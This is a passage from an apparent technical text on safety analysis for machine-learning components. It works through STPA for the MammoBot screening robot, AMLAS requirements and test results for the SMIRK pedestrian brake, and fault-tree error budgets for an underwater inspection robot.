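Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers locked, as it should for an aircraft in the air. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The software's rule and the pilots' action were both sensible, but each relied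 on a false assumption about the state of the aircraft.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

An STPA analyst first lists the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, then looks for unsafe control actions, and finally works out the scenarios that could produce them. Stefanakos and colleagues do not print a list of losses or hazards, so this one is a reconstruction from their description of the robot:

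- **L1:** injury to the patient or to staff, including harm from radiation
- **L2:** a cancer that screening should have found and did not
- **L3:** loss of the patient's privacy or dignity
- **H1:** the arms push the patient further or harder than her body can bear [L1]
- **H2:** the patient is in a posture she cannot hold, with nothing supporting her [L1]
- **H3:** the patient receives an X-ray that cannot produce a usable image [L1, L2]
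- **H4:** somebody other than the patient is close to the machine during an exposure [L1]

The brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause, so an analyst can trace any requirement back to the losses it is meant to prevent. Inverting H3 gives the system safety requirement that the patient must receive an X-ray only when it can produce a usable image.

L2 belongs on the list for the same reason as the warehouse's stalled deliveries. With L2 included, the team's rating for a failure to detect the patient's posture looks too low. The team rated it an "Annoyance", the lowest of its four levels, because the radiographer can take over and adjust the posture manually. But MammoBot is meant for patients whom staff cannot position by hand, and for some of them the failure could end the session without an image.

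The control structure is a diagram of the system's controllers and what they control, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. MammoBot's radiographer would be at the top. She tells the robot's software to start a stage, approves its planned movement, and triggers the X-ray exposure. The software commands the arms to move, hold or soften. Posture readings, forces, the finished image and the patient's words return as feedback. The patient appears twice, as the body that the arms support and as a controller, because she can refuse consent or say "stop".

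Leveson and Thomas say that drawing this diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback needed to choose a safe command. Here, drawing it leads us to ask how the radiographer knows that the patient is still at the moment of exposure. She can watch the patient, but a slide of a few millimetres is hard to see, so she depends on the display.

Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a flowchart of the session instead. It covers eight main stages, from start-up to the patient's release, and marks which steps are manual and which are automated. They built it with radiographers, radiologists and roboticists, and drew on meetings with the Spinal Injuries Association, a charity. The flowchart shows the required order of steps well, but it shows less clearly what information each person or program has when acting.

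### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

Whether a command is safe depends on its context, so analysts identify the contexts in which each command leads to a hazard. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. The table applies these four categories to two of MammoBot's commands. Most of the entries have a counterpart in the published analysis.

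| How the command is unsafe | X-ray exposure (radiographer) | Arm support (robot's software) |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The patient is in position but no exposure follows, so she is held for longer | The patient is in a posture she cannot keep and the arms do not hold her |
| Given | An exposure begins that nobody intended | The arms hold her with too much force |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The exposure begins before her posture is stable | The arms start to move before she is ready |
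| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The exposure lasts longer than the image needs | The arms relax while she still depends on them |

The premature exposure is UCA28 in the team's list, where the radiographer triggers the X-ray before verifying that the patient's posture is stable. Leveson and Thomas want an entry's context to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes or has checked, since an unchecked exposure does no harm if the patient happens to be still. In their form, the entry would read, "The radiographer triggers the X-ray exposure while the patient's posture is changing [H3]."

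### From the premature exposure to a constraint

The analyst next asks why a competent radiographer would do this. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, obey an unsafe command from another controller, or act on a false belief about the situation. The team's table gives one cause for UCA28, "rushed workflow", which counts as a bad rule because staff learn to skip checks when a clinic runs late.

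A wrong belief about the patient's posture could arise in several ways that the entry does not mention. The display might show a reading from before the last adjustment. The software might misclassify a slow slide as stillness. The radiographer might read "posture detected" as "posture stable", which are separate conditions in this system. These causes need different remedies. For example, slowing the clinic's pace would not correct an outdated reading.

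Analysts also have to consider correct commands that are not carried out as intended. For example, if the radiographer triggers the exposure at the right moment but the X-ray tube has to warm up, the patient may have moved by the time it fires. The team found this delay with its other technique.

Newcomers to STPA tend to struggle with scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing them, to help beginners and to help reviewers find gaps, such as an entry that gives only a single two-word cause.

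Inverting the unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller: the radiographer must not trigger the exposure while the patient's posture is changing. Uber's crash in Tempe showed that such a rule gives little protection if it depends on one person's attention. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore built the constraint into the machine. Their original requirement R16 had the system maintain the posture during X-rays and notify the radiographer of deviations, but left her to act on the notice. The revised R16 enables the exposure only when the system has confirmed that the posture is stable, the arms are motionless and the patient is ready, all at the same time. A new requirement, R24, keeps the exposure locked until the patient has also agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Another, R21, imposes a minimum waiting period after any change of posture.

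The analysis also changed a requirement, R1, that had looked harmless. R1 originally required the system to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second, so a robot that met it would have carried out a premature command as quickly as a well-timed one. The one-second limit now applies only after the safety checks have passed.

The new requirements don't give figures for how little movement counts as "stable" or how long the waiting period lasts. Someone training a model could not postpone those decisions as a programmer could.

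### What the constraint would demand of a learned component

Suppose the team trained a neural network to judge from thermal images whether the patient's posture is stable. (Figures for this network are also hypothetical, except where stated.) The network would be required to report "stable", "changing" or "cannot tell" before each exposure, and only "stable" would open the lock.

The ML safety requirement needs separate limits for false "changing" and false "stable" outputs, because the first keeps the patient in an uncomfortable position a little longer, while the second may expose her to a second dose of radiation.

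It also needs a definition of "stable" based on how fast the patient is moving, because movement during the exposure blurs the image. The team's original requirements include an accuracy of 5 mm for the patient's posture, but that figure applies to her position. If a developer reused it and defined the patient as stable when she had moved less than 5 mm in the past two seconds, a woman slowly sliding at 2 mm per second would pass, having moved only 4 mm. She would then slide another 2 mm during a one-second exposure.

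If the radiographers decided that an image tolerates no more than half a millimetre of movement, the limit would be 0.5 mm per second, and the network would have to detect a 1 mm shift within its two seconds. A thermal camera may not be able to show so small a shift. In that case training would not help, and the team would do better to use the force sensors to detect the movement. The team could find this out before collecting any training images.

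The scenarios would also affect which data to collect. The team lists involuntary movement as a cause of spoiled images, so the network would need examples of patients with muscle spasms, in each imaging position, with the robot's arms in view. A mannequin and a healthy colleague could supply few of these. The timing would be convenient. According to the University of York's *New study to create assistance robots in breast screening patients with limited mobility* (2024), one purpose of the prototype is to gather data, although the announcement does not state that the data are for training.

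### What each technique found

The team also used Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), a version of the guide-word method HAZOP for computer-based systems. Its five guide words are *omission*, *commission* (a service delivered when none was required), *early*, *late* and *value*. The team applied them to 18 actions and decisions in the flowchart. Of the 90 resulting combinations, it kept the 77 that made sense and rated 33 of those as high hazards.

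The STPA produced 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them rated high, and seven common user errors that can occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. The team used SHARD for technical and procedural faults and limited the STPA to commands that people issue, so the totals are not evidence that either technique is better. A full STPA would also have covered commands from the robot's software.

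The premature exposure appeared in both the SHARD and STPA analyses. The SHARD entry gave the cause as a failed interlock, a wrong readiness signal or a bypassed check, and the STPA entry gave it as a radiographer in a hurry. A team might have made the interlock more reliable if it had only the SHARD entry, or added a warning to the screen if it had only the STPA entry.

Other hazards appeared in only one list. The SHARD list included a stop command that reaches only some motors, so that part of the robot keeps moving. The restricted STPA could not capture this hazard because the person who said "stop" did nothing wrong. The STPA list included a patient who is frightened by the moving arms and jerks into them, or who misunderstands when the session is over and moves too soon. STPA considered the patient's own actions, while SHARD mostly considered how the system checks her condition.

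Leveson developed the method for hazards like the frightened patient, who gets hurt even though the arms follow the approved path at the approved speed, the sensors work and the radiographer is watching. An analyst who lists only failures would miss this hazard. Stefanakos and colleagues go further and conclude that many of the hazards they found come from timing, premature action and misread signals rather than broken components. That is believable, but their method could hardly have led to a different conclusion, since half of it looked only at human actions. The SHARD table also lists many blocked cameras, calibration errors and stuck interlocks.

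The team wrote 19 requirements before the analysis, then revised all of them and added eight. It traced 13 of the resulting 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. The team made these revisions on paper, so nobody yet knows how many would prevent an injury.

The two techniques seem to have left one hazard unresolved. The SHARD analysis gave a high rating to the arms relaxing while the patient still relies on them, because she could lose her balance. Yet the revised R12 requires the arms to soften automatically when the system detects discomfort, and the new R25 requires the same after a fault or an interruption. Like the Cruise car's pull-over, this is a sensible default that is dangerous in one context. A softened arm may still carry enough of her weight, but neither requirement specifies how much it must carry. If the team had listed "soften" among the software's commands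 and asked when it would be unsafe, it would probably have added an exception for when the patient is relying on the arms.

### What STPA leaves out

An STPA can only find hazards that involve the controllers and commands in its diagram. The MammoBot team attributed every unsafe control action to the radiographer or the patient, leaving out the carer. Neither of its tables includes a carer who is still beside the patient when the exposure starts (hazard H4 above), and R24 does not require anyone to check that the room is clear. The hospital's ordinary radiation rules may well cover this. But a patient who cannot sit up unaided may need someone next to her until the arms have taken her weight, so the robot could make those rules harder to follow.

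Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom seldom matter much, because a command that an analyst has mislabelled as feedback will still turn up among the scenarios. This reasoning works for a mislabelled arrow but not for a person who is missing from the diagram. They also acknowledge that a control structure does not normally show purely physical relationships, such as proximity. That omission is serious for a robot that works between a wheelchair and an X-ray machine, so the team needs another way to look for places where a hand could get trapped.

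STPA also does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas designed it as a worst-case method, so an analyst must keep an unsafe control action on the list even if it is unlikely or a safeguard already exists. This makes it hard to dismiss a hazard as an "insane hypothetical", as Cruise's employees did, but it also leaves the analyst with a long list and no indication of which entries will happen often. The MammoBot team's high, medium and low ratings are its own judgements of how severe and immediate the harm would be. Other users have also seen a need for ratings. Berger's *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, offers optional extensions to the method and lists "Risk Priority Number" among its keywords.

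Leveson objects that probabilities only make sense for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. This argument is strong for ordinary software, since a program with a wrong requirement fails every time the situation arises. It is weaker for a learned component, because engineers can count its errors on a test set, although the count holds only for conditions like those in the test. The developers of the hypothetical posture network would need to know how many false "stable" reports are acceptable, and STPA has no step that would give them this number.

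## A pedestrian emergency brake: from two hazards to numerical requirements

A hazard analysis such as STPA produces requirements in words, but the developers of a learned component also need to know how many errors of each kind they may allow. AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases for learned components, covers how to turn these requirements into numerical ones. A Swedish group used it to build SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. The group published its requirements, data and test results, so outsiders can check where each number came from.

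### The first two stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues divide the method into six stages:

1. Scoping: decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Requirements: restate them as ML safety requirements.
3. Data management: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Model learning: train the model and test it internally.
5. Model verification: test it on data that played no part in its development.
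6. Model deployment: build it into the system and test the whole.

The engineers finish each stage with a written argument, and the six arguments together form the component's safety case. They work through the stages alongside development and repeat them as needed. If they find during verification that the model cannot meet a requirement in some conditions, they may retrain it, collect more data or reconsider the requirement. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues present this kind of work as a supplement to established safety processes, which still apply.

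For the first stage, the engineers need the system safety requirements, including a target for acceptable risk, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role. They work out how the component could contribute to each hazard and write allocated requirements to control those contributions. As with the warehouse vehicle, these requirements do not mention any machine-learning technology or metric. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detection must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. Reviewers can later check the model's figures against this requirement. If the requirement were "93% accuracy", they would have no basis for judging whether 93% was enough.

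In the second stage, the engineers write ML safety requirements for performance, measured by quantities such as the miss rate, and for robustness. Robustness is how well the model handles inputs that differ somewhat from its training examples, such as a flooded road or the output of a failing sensor. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, because a model can usually reduce its misses by raising more false alarms.

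The engineers then check that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. They can ask experts to review the requirements, or they can simulate a system whose component meets them, which they could do before training anything. If a simulated car hits people even though its detector performs exactly as required, the requirements are wrong.

### Missed pedestrians and ghost braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK assists a human driver, who does all the steering and normal braking. Its radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. When that time falls below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network that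 draws a box around any person it finds. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. If they do, and the detection also satisfies a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The team built prototypes, drafted system requirements and then held a hazard workshop, which identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian. The severity is very high, but the driver can still brake, so the team rated controllability as high. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

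The driver is a better safeguard here than Uber's operator was in Tempe, because he is driving and not just watching. But an emergency brake is most useful when he has failed to react, and in those encounters his ability to brake does not protect the pedestrian.

One system safety requirement covers both hazards. SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team wrote an ML safety requirement for each half:

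- For "if", the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below 4 seconds.
- For "only if", it must reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data.

The requirement for "only if" no longer matches the hazard, which is braking for something that is not a person. Rejecting unfamiliar input could leave some ghost braking in place, because a life-size cardboard figure of a walking man may closely resemble the training data. It could also make the system miss pedestrians in unusual clothes, who may not resemble that data.

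### The limits and the operating domain

For objects with a time to collision below 4 seconds, the team set six performance requirements:

- Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
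- Locate pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.
- Process at least ten images per second.

Four robustness requirements ask for the same performance throughout the operating domain, whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose.

The team kept the domain tiny so that they could finish a complete safety case. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a marked single-lane country road between open green fields, with no other traffic. It is daytime, the weather is clear, and the sun is overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

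The 80-metre limit fits the 4-second threshold. At 70 km/h, a car travels 19.4 metres per second, or 78 metres in 4 seconds (this calculation and the other checks below are the author's own). The fit is imperfect because the domain also allows a pedestrian to run towards the car. At a combined speed of 85 km/h, the two are 94 metres apart when the 4 seconds begin. SMIRK must identify the runner from that point, but none of the distance-based limits applies until 80 metres. The gap is small, since the car and runner close those 14 metres in 0.6 seconds.

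### Where the figures came from

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues' *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). That team, from the University of York and the car supplier Bosch, considered a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing. They started from the requirement that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and they gave a reason for each figure.

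The car must decide to stop around 50 metres away to brake comfortably from 60 km/h, according to Gauerhof and colleagues. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds, averaging 30 km/h and travelling only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in three seconds if it did not slow down. A delay of 1.5 seconds before braking would account for the difference, but they do not mention one.

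Doubling the distance as a precaution makes detection harder, because a person at 50 metres is half as tall in the image as one at 25 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues measured their own detector by its log-average miss rate, which averages the misses over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. A mistake in the braking distance could therefore turn a requirement that the model nearly meets into one that it falls far short of.

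The five-image rule also had a basis in the York and Bosch design, where the next component in the car ignores changes that last for a single image, so an isolated miss does no harm. Their camera took 30 images per second, so five images covered a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes ten per second, so the same rule covers half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The rule also became looser, because Gauerhof and colleagues allowed no exceptions, while Borg and colleagues allowed 1% in their requirement and 3% in their test report.

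Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how to write a performance requirement. The guidance credits the example to Gauerhof and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain the 93% figure. Borg and colleagues say they validated the threshold empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. This shows that a model can reach 93% in their simulator, but not that the remaining 7% is tolerable. Nobody appears to have derived the figure from an acceptable number of injuries.

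Invented figures can illustrate how to derive a requirement from risk. If drivers fail to brake for one in 10,000 pedestrians in their path, and the public accepts one collision per million such encounters, the automatic brake may fail in one of every 100 encounters in which the driver has failed. Engineers would divide that 1% among the radar, the two networks and the brakes, for example with a fault tree. They would also have to check whether the driver and the camera tend to fail together, as they might in low sun.

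The ghost-braking limit needs the same analysis. Suppose a car meets 1,000 harmless objects a year that the radar places on a collision course, and examines each in ten images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image, the detector could produce ten false positives a year. Each could cause ghost braking, because SMIRK can brake on a single image. The actual number depends on how often the radar reports such objects, which the SMIRK requirements do not specify.

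### Images and encounters

The risk calculation is about encounters with people, but most of SMIRK's limits are about images. To convert between the two, engineers need to know how misses are distributed over time.

Suppose the detector misses 7% of images, the most it is allowed, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of at most one miss in five images is 0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.696 + 0.262, or about 96%. This is below the 99% needed to meet the five-image requirement. The miss rate would have to be about 3.3% or lower to reach 99%.

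Real misses cluster, as they did for the warehouse camera. On SMIRK's final test data, the pedestrian detector alone missed 210 images of people within 80 metres. Of the 152,395 five-image sequences, 201 contained two or more of those misses, compared with about three if the misses had been scattered at random.

Brakes with the same 7% miss rate per image can therefore differ greatly in safety. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a person in all of ten consecutive images is about three in a trillion. If the errors are completely correlated, the detector never detects about one pedestrian in 14.

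A safer requirement would limit failures per encounter. For example, it could require the component to detect the pedestrian before the last point at which braking can prevent a collision in at least 99% of encounters. The team would then also have to count encounters in its tests. About 300 independent encounters without a failure are enough to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence. SMIRK's final test used more than 200,000 images, but its images of people came from 1,848 scripted walks by three simulated figures. Those walks are not independent samples of the people a car might meet.

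### From the hazards to the data

Gauerhof and colleagues show how safety requirements lead to specific requirements for data. The requirement to locate a pedestrian within 50 centimetres depends on the boxes people draw when labelling the training images. If a box leaves out an arm, a detector can appear to meet the limit while its true error is larger. If the boxes are too large, empty road counts as a person and the car becomes unusable. They therefore require each box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

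The system must keep working through known component failures, so the dataset needs images showing the effects of failures such as a scratched lens. It also needs images of people at least 50 metres away because of the 50-metre requirement.

They then compared these demands with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe on which they had trained their detector. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car. No pedestrians were running, and there were no British pelican crossings. The videos also lacked people with disabilities and fog, in which the car was supposed to drive. A good average score on JAAD would not have revealed these gaps. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public dataset can help a team explore and refine its requirements but could not satisfy the ones they had written.

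Borg and colleagues generated their own images, so they could design the data around 20 data requirements, each meant to support the ML safety requirements. They chose eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: three women, three men, a boy and a male road worker. They simulated 616 walks for each figure, varying the speed, angle and distance. The slowest speed was 1 metre per second, so no figure stood still, even though one data requirement was to include stationary pedestrians and the team knew that some detection systems have difficulty with them.

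The team trained the networks on images of two men and a woman, and kept the businesswoman, the boy and the road worker for the final test. Images of the same figure look so alike that using a figure in both training and testing would have made the test too easy. But with this split, neither network saw a child or a road worker in training, although the operating domain includes both.

### What the tests found

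Engineers from a partner company who had not developed the model ran the final tests. The table gives the results for the pedestrian detector alone and with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
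| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written; 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but with the anomaly detector it fails the five-image requirement as written. The accuracy figure divides correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%.

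Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have failed the ghost-braking limit. The team had set the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold to keep false positives at 0.1% on images held back from training, but new shapes such as pyramids produced a higher rate. The anomaly detector rejected all of these shapes. It removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses.

Most of those extra misses were of the road worker, whose job involves standing in the road. Based on the team's results for each type of pedestrian, 2,546 were of the road worker, 203 of the boy and 13 of the businesswoman, all within 50 metres. The scripts were identical for the three figures, so each probably accounts for about a third of the close images. If so, the complete component missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of the close images showing that figure, which is above the 7% limit.

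Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they regarded as the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK met them. They did not run the same check for the road worker. The anomaly detector rejected him as unlike the training data, as the requirement for "only if" prescribed. In the running system, once the detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected for the rest of the encounter, so an error in one image can deprive the road worker of the brake's entire benefit.

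The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the road worker. Those four successes are weak evidence, because a system that failed in one of every 12 encounters with him would still pass four tests in a row about 70% of the time.

In two of the 25 encounters, the car still hit the pedestrian. In the first, she started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting her. In the second, she started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. The paper does not explain why about a second of full braking had almost no effect in the second encounter.

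Both collisions counted as passes, because the requirement was to start braking and SMIRK did. A better detector could not have prevented either one, since detection was immediate. A requirement based on the loss would have limited the impact speed, or specified that the car stop in time wherever physically possible. If the team had simulated these encounters with a perfect detector, as AMLAS suggests for validating requirements, it would have seen both collisions before training the model.

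### What counts as a pedestrian

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an instruction such as "watch out for pedestrians" means and what a written requirement captures. Society lets an accountable human driver interpret the instruction while driving, but SMIRK's team had to specify its meaning in advance.

SMIRK's requirements define a pedestrian as an upright person. The component is not designed to detect someone sitting or lying on the road, including someone who has fallen. The training data narrow the definition further, to people who look enough like three simulated figures. None of those figures pushes a bicycle, as the woman in Tempe was doing. Borg and colleagues state these restrictions and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. A manufacturer would need another safeguard for the people SMIRK excludes.

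"Imminent" has a similar problem. A man walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second may be 6 metres from the car's path when the predicted time to collision falls below 4 seconds. He will most likely stop at the edge, but SMIRK calculates the collision as if he will keep walking, and brakes with full force. This would be as dangerous as braking for a ghost, although the detector has correctly detected a pedestrian. The problem does not arise in the simulator, because the operating domain contains only pedestrians who never change speed.

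The team counted a detection as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Anything lower was a false positive. This included badly placed boxes around a distant child, even though braking for the child would be right. Such boxes made up most of the false positives that remained after the anomaly detector, so the 0.015% in the table probably overstates the danger of ghost braking in these tests.

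The team closed part of the gap through a formal inspection, in which expert reviewers examined the requirements from assigned perspectives. As a result, the team added the robustness requirements on size and appearance. The "only if" requirement stayed in place, perhaps because an anomaly detector was the main purpose of the research project.

### Lessons from SMIRK and later uses of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues regard the lack of realistic negative examples as a main weakness of training in a simulator. Simulated images contain only what somebody has scripted, and the networks' negative examples were empty fields and a few cylinders. The ghost-braking tests used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so they provide almost no evidence about the deer, bin bags and posters of people that a real car would meet.

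The team also found that choosing which trained model to keep involves a safety decision. Developers rank candidate models with a formula, and one based only on average precision may favour a model that performs worse on children. The team considered adding terms for fairness or for pedestrians' size, but chose a single simple measure because people could understand it. Staff also needed training in the measures, since many could not see how a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive.

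The team experimented informally with early prototypes before applying AMLAS and could still use what it had learned, which supports allowing exploratory training before the requirements are fixed. Applying AMLAS took considerable work even for one pedestrian in perfect weather, because it requires 34 separate documents and other items of evidence. The industrial partners were reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, so who did what is mostly unclear from the published record.

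The method has spread since 2022. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) published the York work in a reliability-engineering journal as *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward. Researchers have also applied AMLAS to the treatment of sepsis.

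Writing the requirements remains difficult. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) survey ways to write them and warn that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning well.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists safety-case work on SMIRK, on the component of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts other road users' movements, and on small experimental vehicles trained by reinforcement learning. The paper itself covers vision-language-action models, which can turn camera images and text directly into driving commands. If such a model has no separate pedestrian detector, engineers have no obvious component to which they can apply a limit on missed pedestrians, and would have to set the limit on the car's behaviour instead.

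## Mobile robots: deriving an error budget from a fault tree

To judge an accuracy threshold such as SMIRK's 93%, an engineer needs to know how many accidents it would allow. To work this out, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners have proposed using guide words to find hazards, arranging the results in a fault tree, and dividing a tolerable accident rate among its events.

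Their main example is a small underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work from 2020 to 2022, and the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project page describes a plan to demonstrate the work on two real underwater vehicles. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation of one of these vehicles in a computer model of a laboratory wave tank.

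The robot follows a planned route and docks at the end. On the way, a neural network detects six kinds of object in the camera images, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage, and passes its detections to the path-planning software. Dong and colleagues began with what the stakeholders want from a mission: the robot should recognise every asset it has to inspect, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely.

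### Guide words for a robot and its network

In a HAZOP, a team of specialists divides the system into nodes that each perform one function. The team applies the guide words to each node's attributes, such as the value of the data it sends. For every dangerous deviation from the designers' intention, the team records the hazard, its causes and possible remedies.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends this to how people build the network and to the network's interior. Its method, HILLS, has three levels. The table gives simplified entries from the two papers on the underwater robot.

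| Level | Node | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to network | No action | Erratic path | The camera briefly sends nothing | Acoustic guidance |
| System | Data from network to path planner | Wrong value | Unsafe distance, collision or failed inspection | Misclassification | Minimum reliability for critical objects |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Somebody labels an image wrongly | Check the labels |
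| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong output | Unsuitable filter size | Match the filter size to the data |

The first row depends on where the robot works. A warehouse vehicle that receives no images can stop and wait, but an underwater robot that does nothing drifts with the current. Engineers therefore cannot copy the rule "stop when uncertain" from one machine to the other.

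Qi and colleagues kept some of the old guide words but gave them new meanings. For example, *less* refers to an amount of data instead of liquid. They also added words such as *perturbed*, for data that an attacker has altered, and *incapable*, for data that nobody can label. They admit that the choice of guide words is subjective. They illustrate HILLS on one robot and don't compare its results with those of an ordinary HAZOP.

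The system level is the most useful before training because it identifies which of the network's mistakes would be dangerous. The entries for the network's interior mostly explain why a finished network performs badly, which helps with debugging but does not establish how good the network has to be. Qi and colleagues expect remedies at the higher levels to be easier, and they let a team that has already dealt with every hazard skip the interior.

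One of their remedies is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects ">X". They give no value for X, but a fault tree is one way to derive it.

### From deviations to a tree

A HAZOP table does not convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out separate chains of events, each running from one cause to one consequence. In their example, the network misclassifies an asset, the error passes through the rest of the robot's software, and the robot ends up too close to the asset.

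The chains that share a consequence become branches of one tree, with the consequence as the top event and the original causes as the basic events. Where the chains meet, the analysts join them with "and" or "or". If the events are independent, an "and" multiplies their probabilities. For rare events, an "or" roughly adds them.

Engineers can run this calculation upwards, from the parts' failure probabilities to the accident rate, or downwards, from a tolerable accident rate to limits on those probabilities. In the downward calculation, they can divide the tolerable rate among the parts in different ways, since a worse network may be acceptable with a better backup. Dong and colleagues expect a team to try several divisions, see which parts the result is most sensitive to, and retrain the network or change other components until the total accident rate is tolerable.

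The calculation also needs a safety target for the top of the fault tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles for choosing one. For example, British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater robot, they favour a comparison with the human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles who do the same inspections now. But they found too little data on how often those people have accidents, so they left the X in the HAZOP table without a value and urged the industry to start collecting the data.

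Aviation has an advantage here because its regulators publish tolerable failure rates. Underwater robots have since gained their own standard, ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), which includes fault trees among its risk assessment tools.

### A worked error budget

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that people will tolerate one collision per million hours from a mobile robot, and that the robot meets an obstacle 20 times an hour. It has a camera with a neural network, and a backup sensor that fails to stop the robot in 1 of every 100 cases where the network has missed the obstacle.

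In a million hours, the robot meets 20 million obstacles and may hit one of them. A collision requires the network to miss the obstacle *and* the backup to fail, so the tree multiplies the two probabilities:

- Tolerable collisions per encounter: 1 / 20,000,000 = 0.00000005
- Tolerable misses per encounter: 0.00000005 / 0.01 = 0.000005, or 5 per million

In general, the limit on misses is T / (e × b), where T is the tolerable number of collisions per hour, e is the number of encounters per hour and b is the share of misses in which the backup also fails.

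In this calculation, missed obstacles account for the entire tolerable collision rate. If faults in the brakes and the path planner account for half of it, the network may miss only 2.5 obstacles per million.

Now suppose the two sensors share a weakness, as the warehouse vehicle's camera and scanner did with a man lying on the floor. If the backup therefore fails in 1 of 10 of the network's misses, the network's limit drops tenfold, to one miss in two million encounters. This can happen even if the backup detects 99.9% of all obstacles, because the budget depends on how well it detects the ones the network has missed. Sensor datasheets do not normally include that rate.

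### The cost of proof

A team may meet a limit of 5 misses per million but be unable to show it. If a network misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n encounters without a miss. To support a limit of p with 95% confidence, n must be large enough for this chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p encounters, or 600,000 for a limit of 5 per million.

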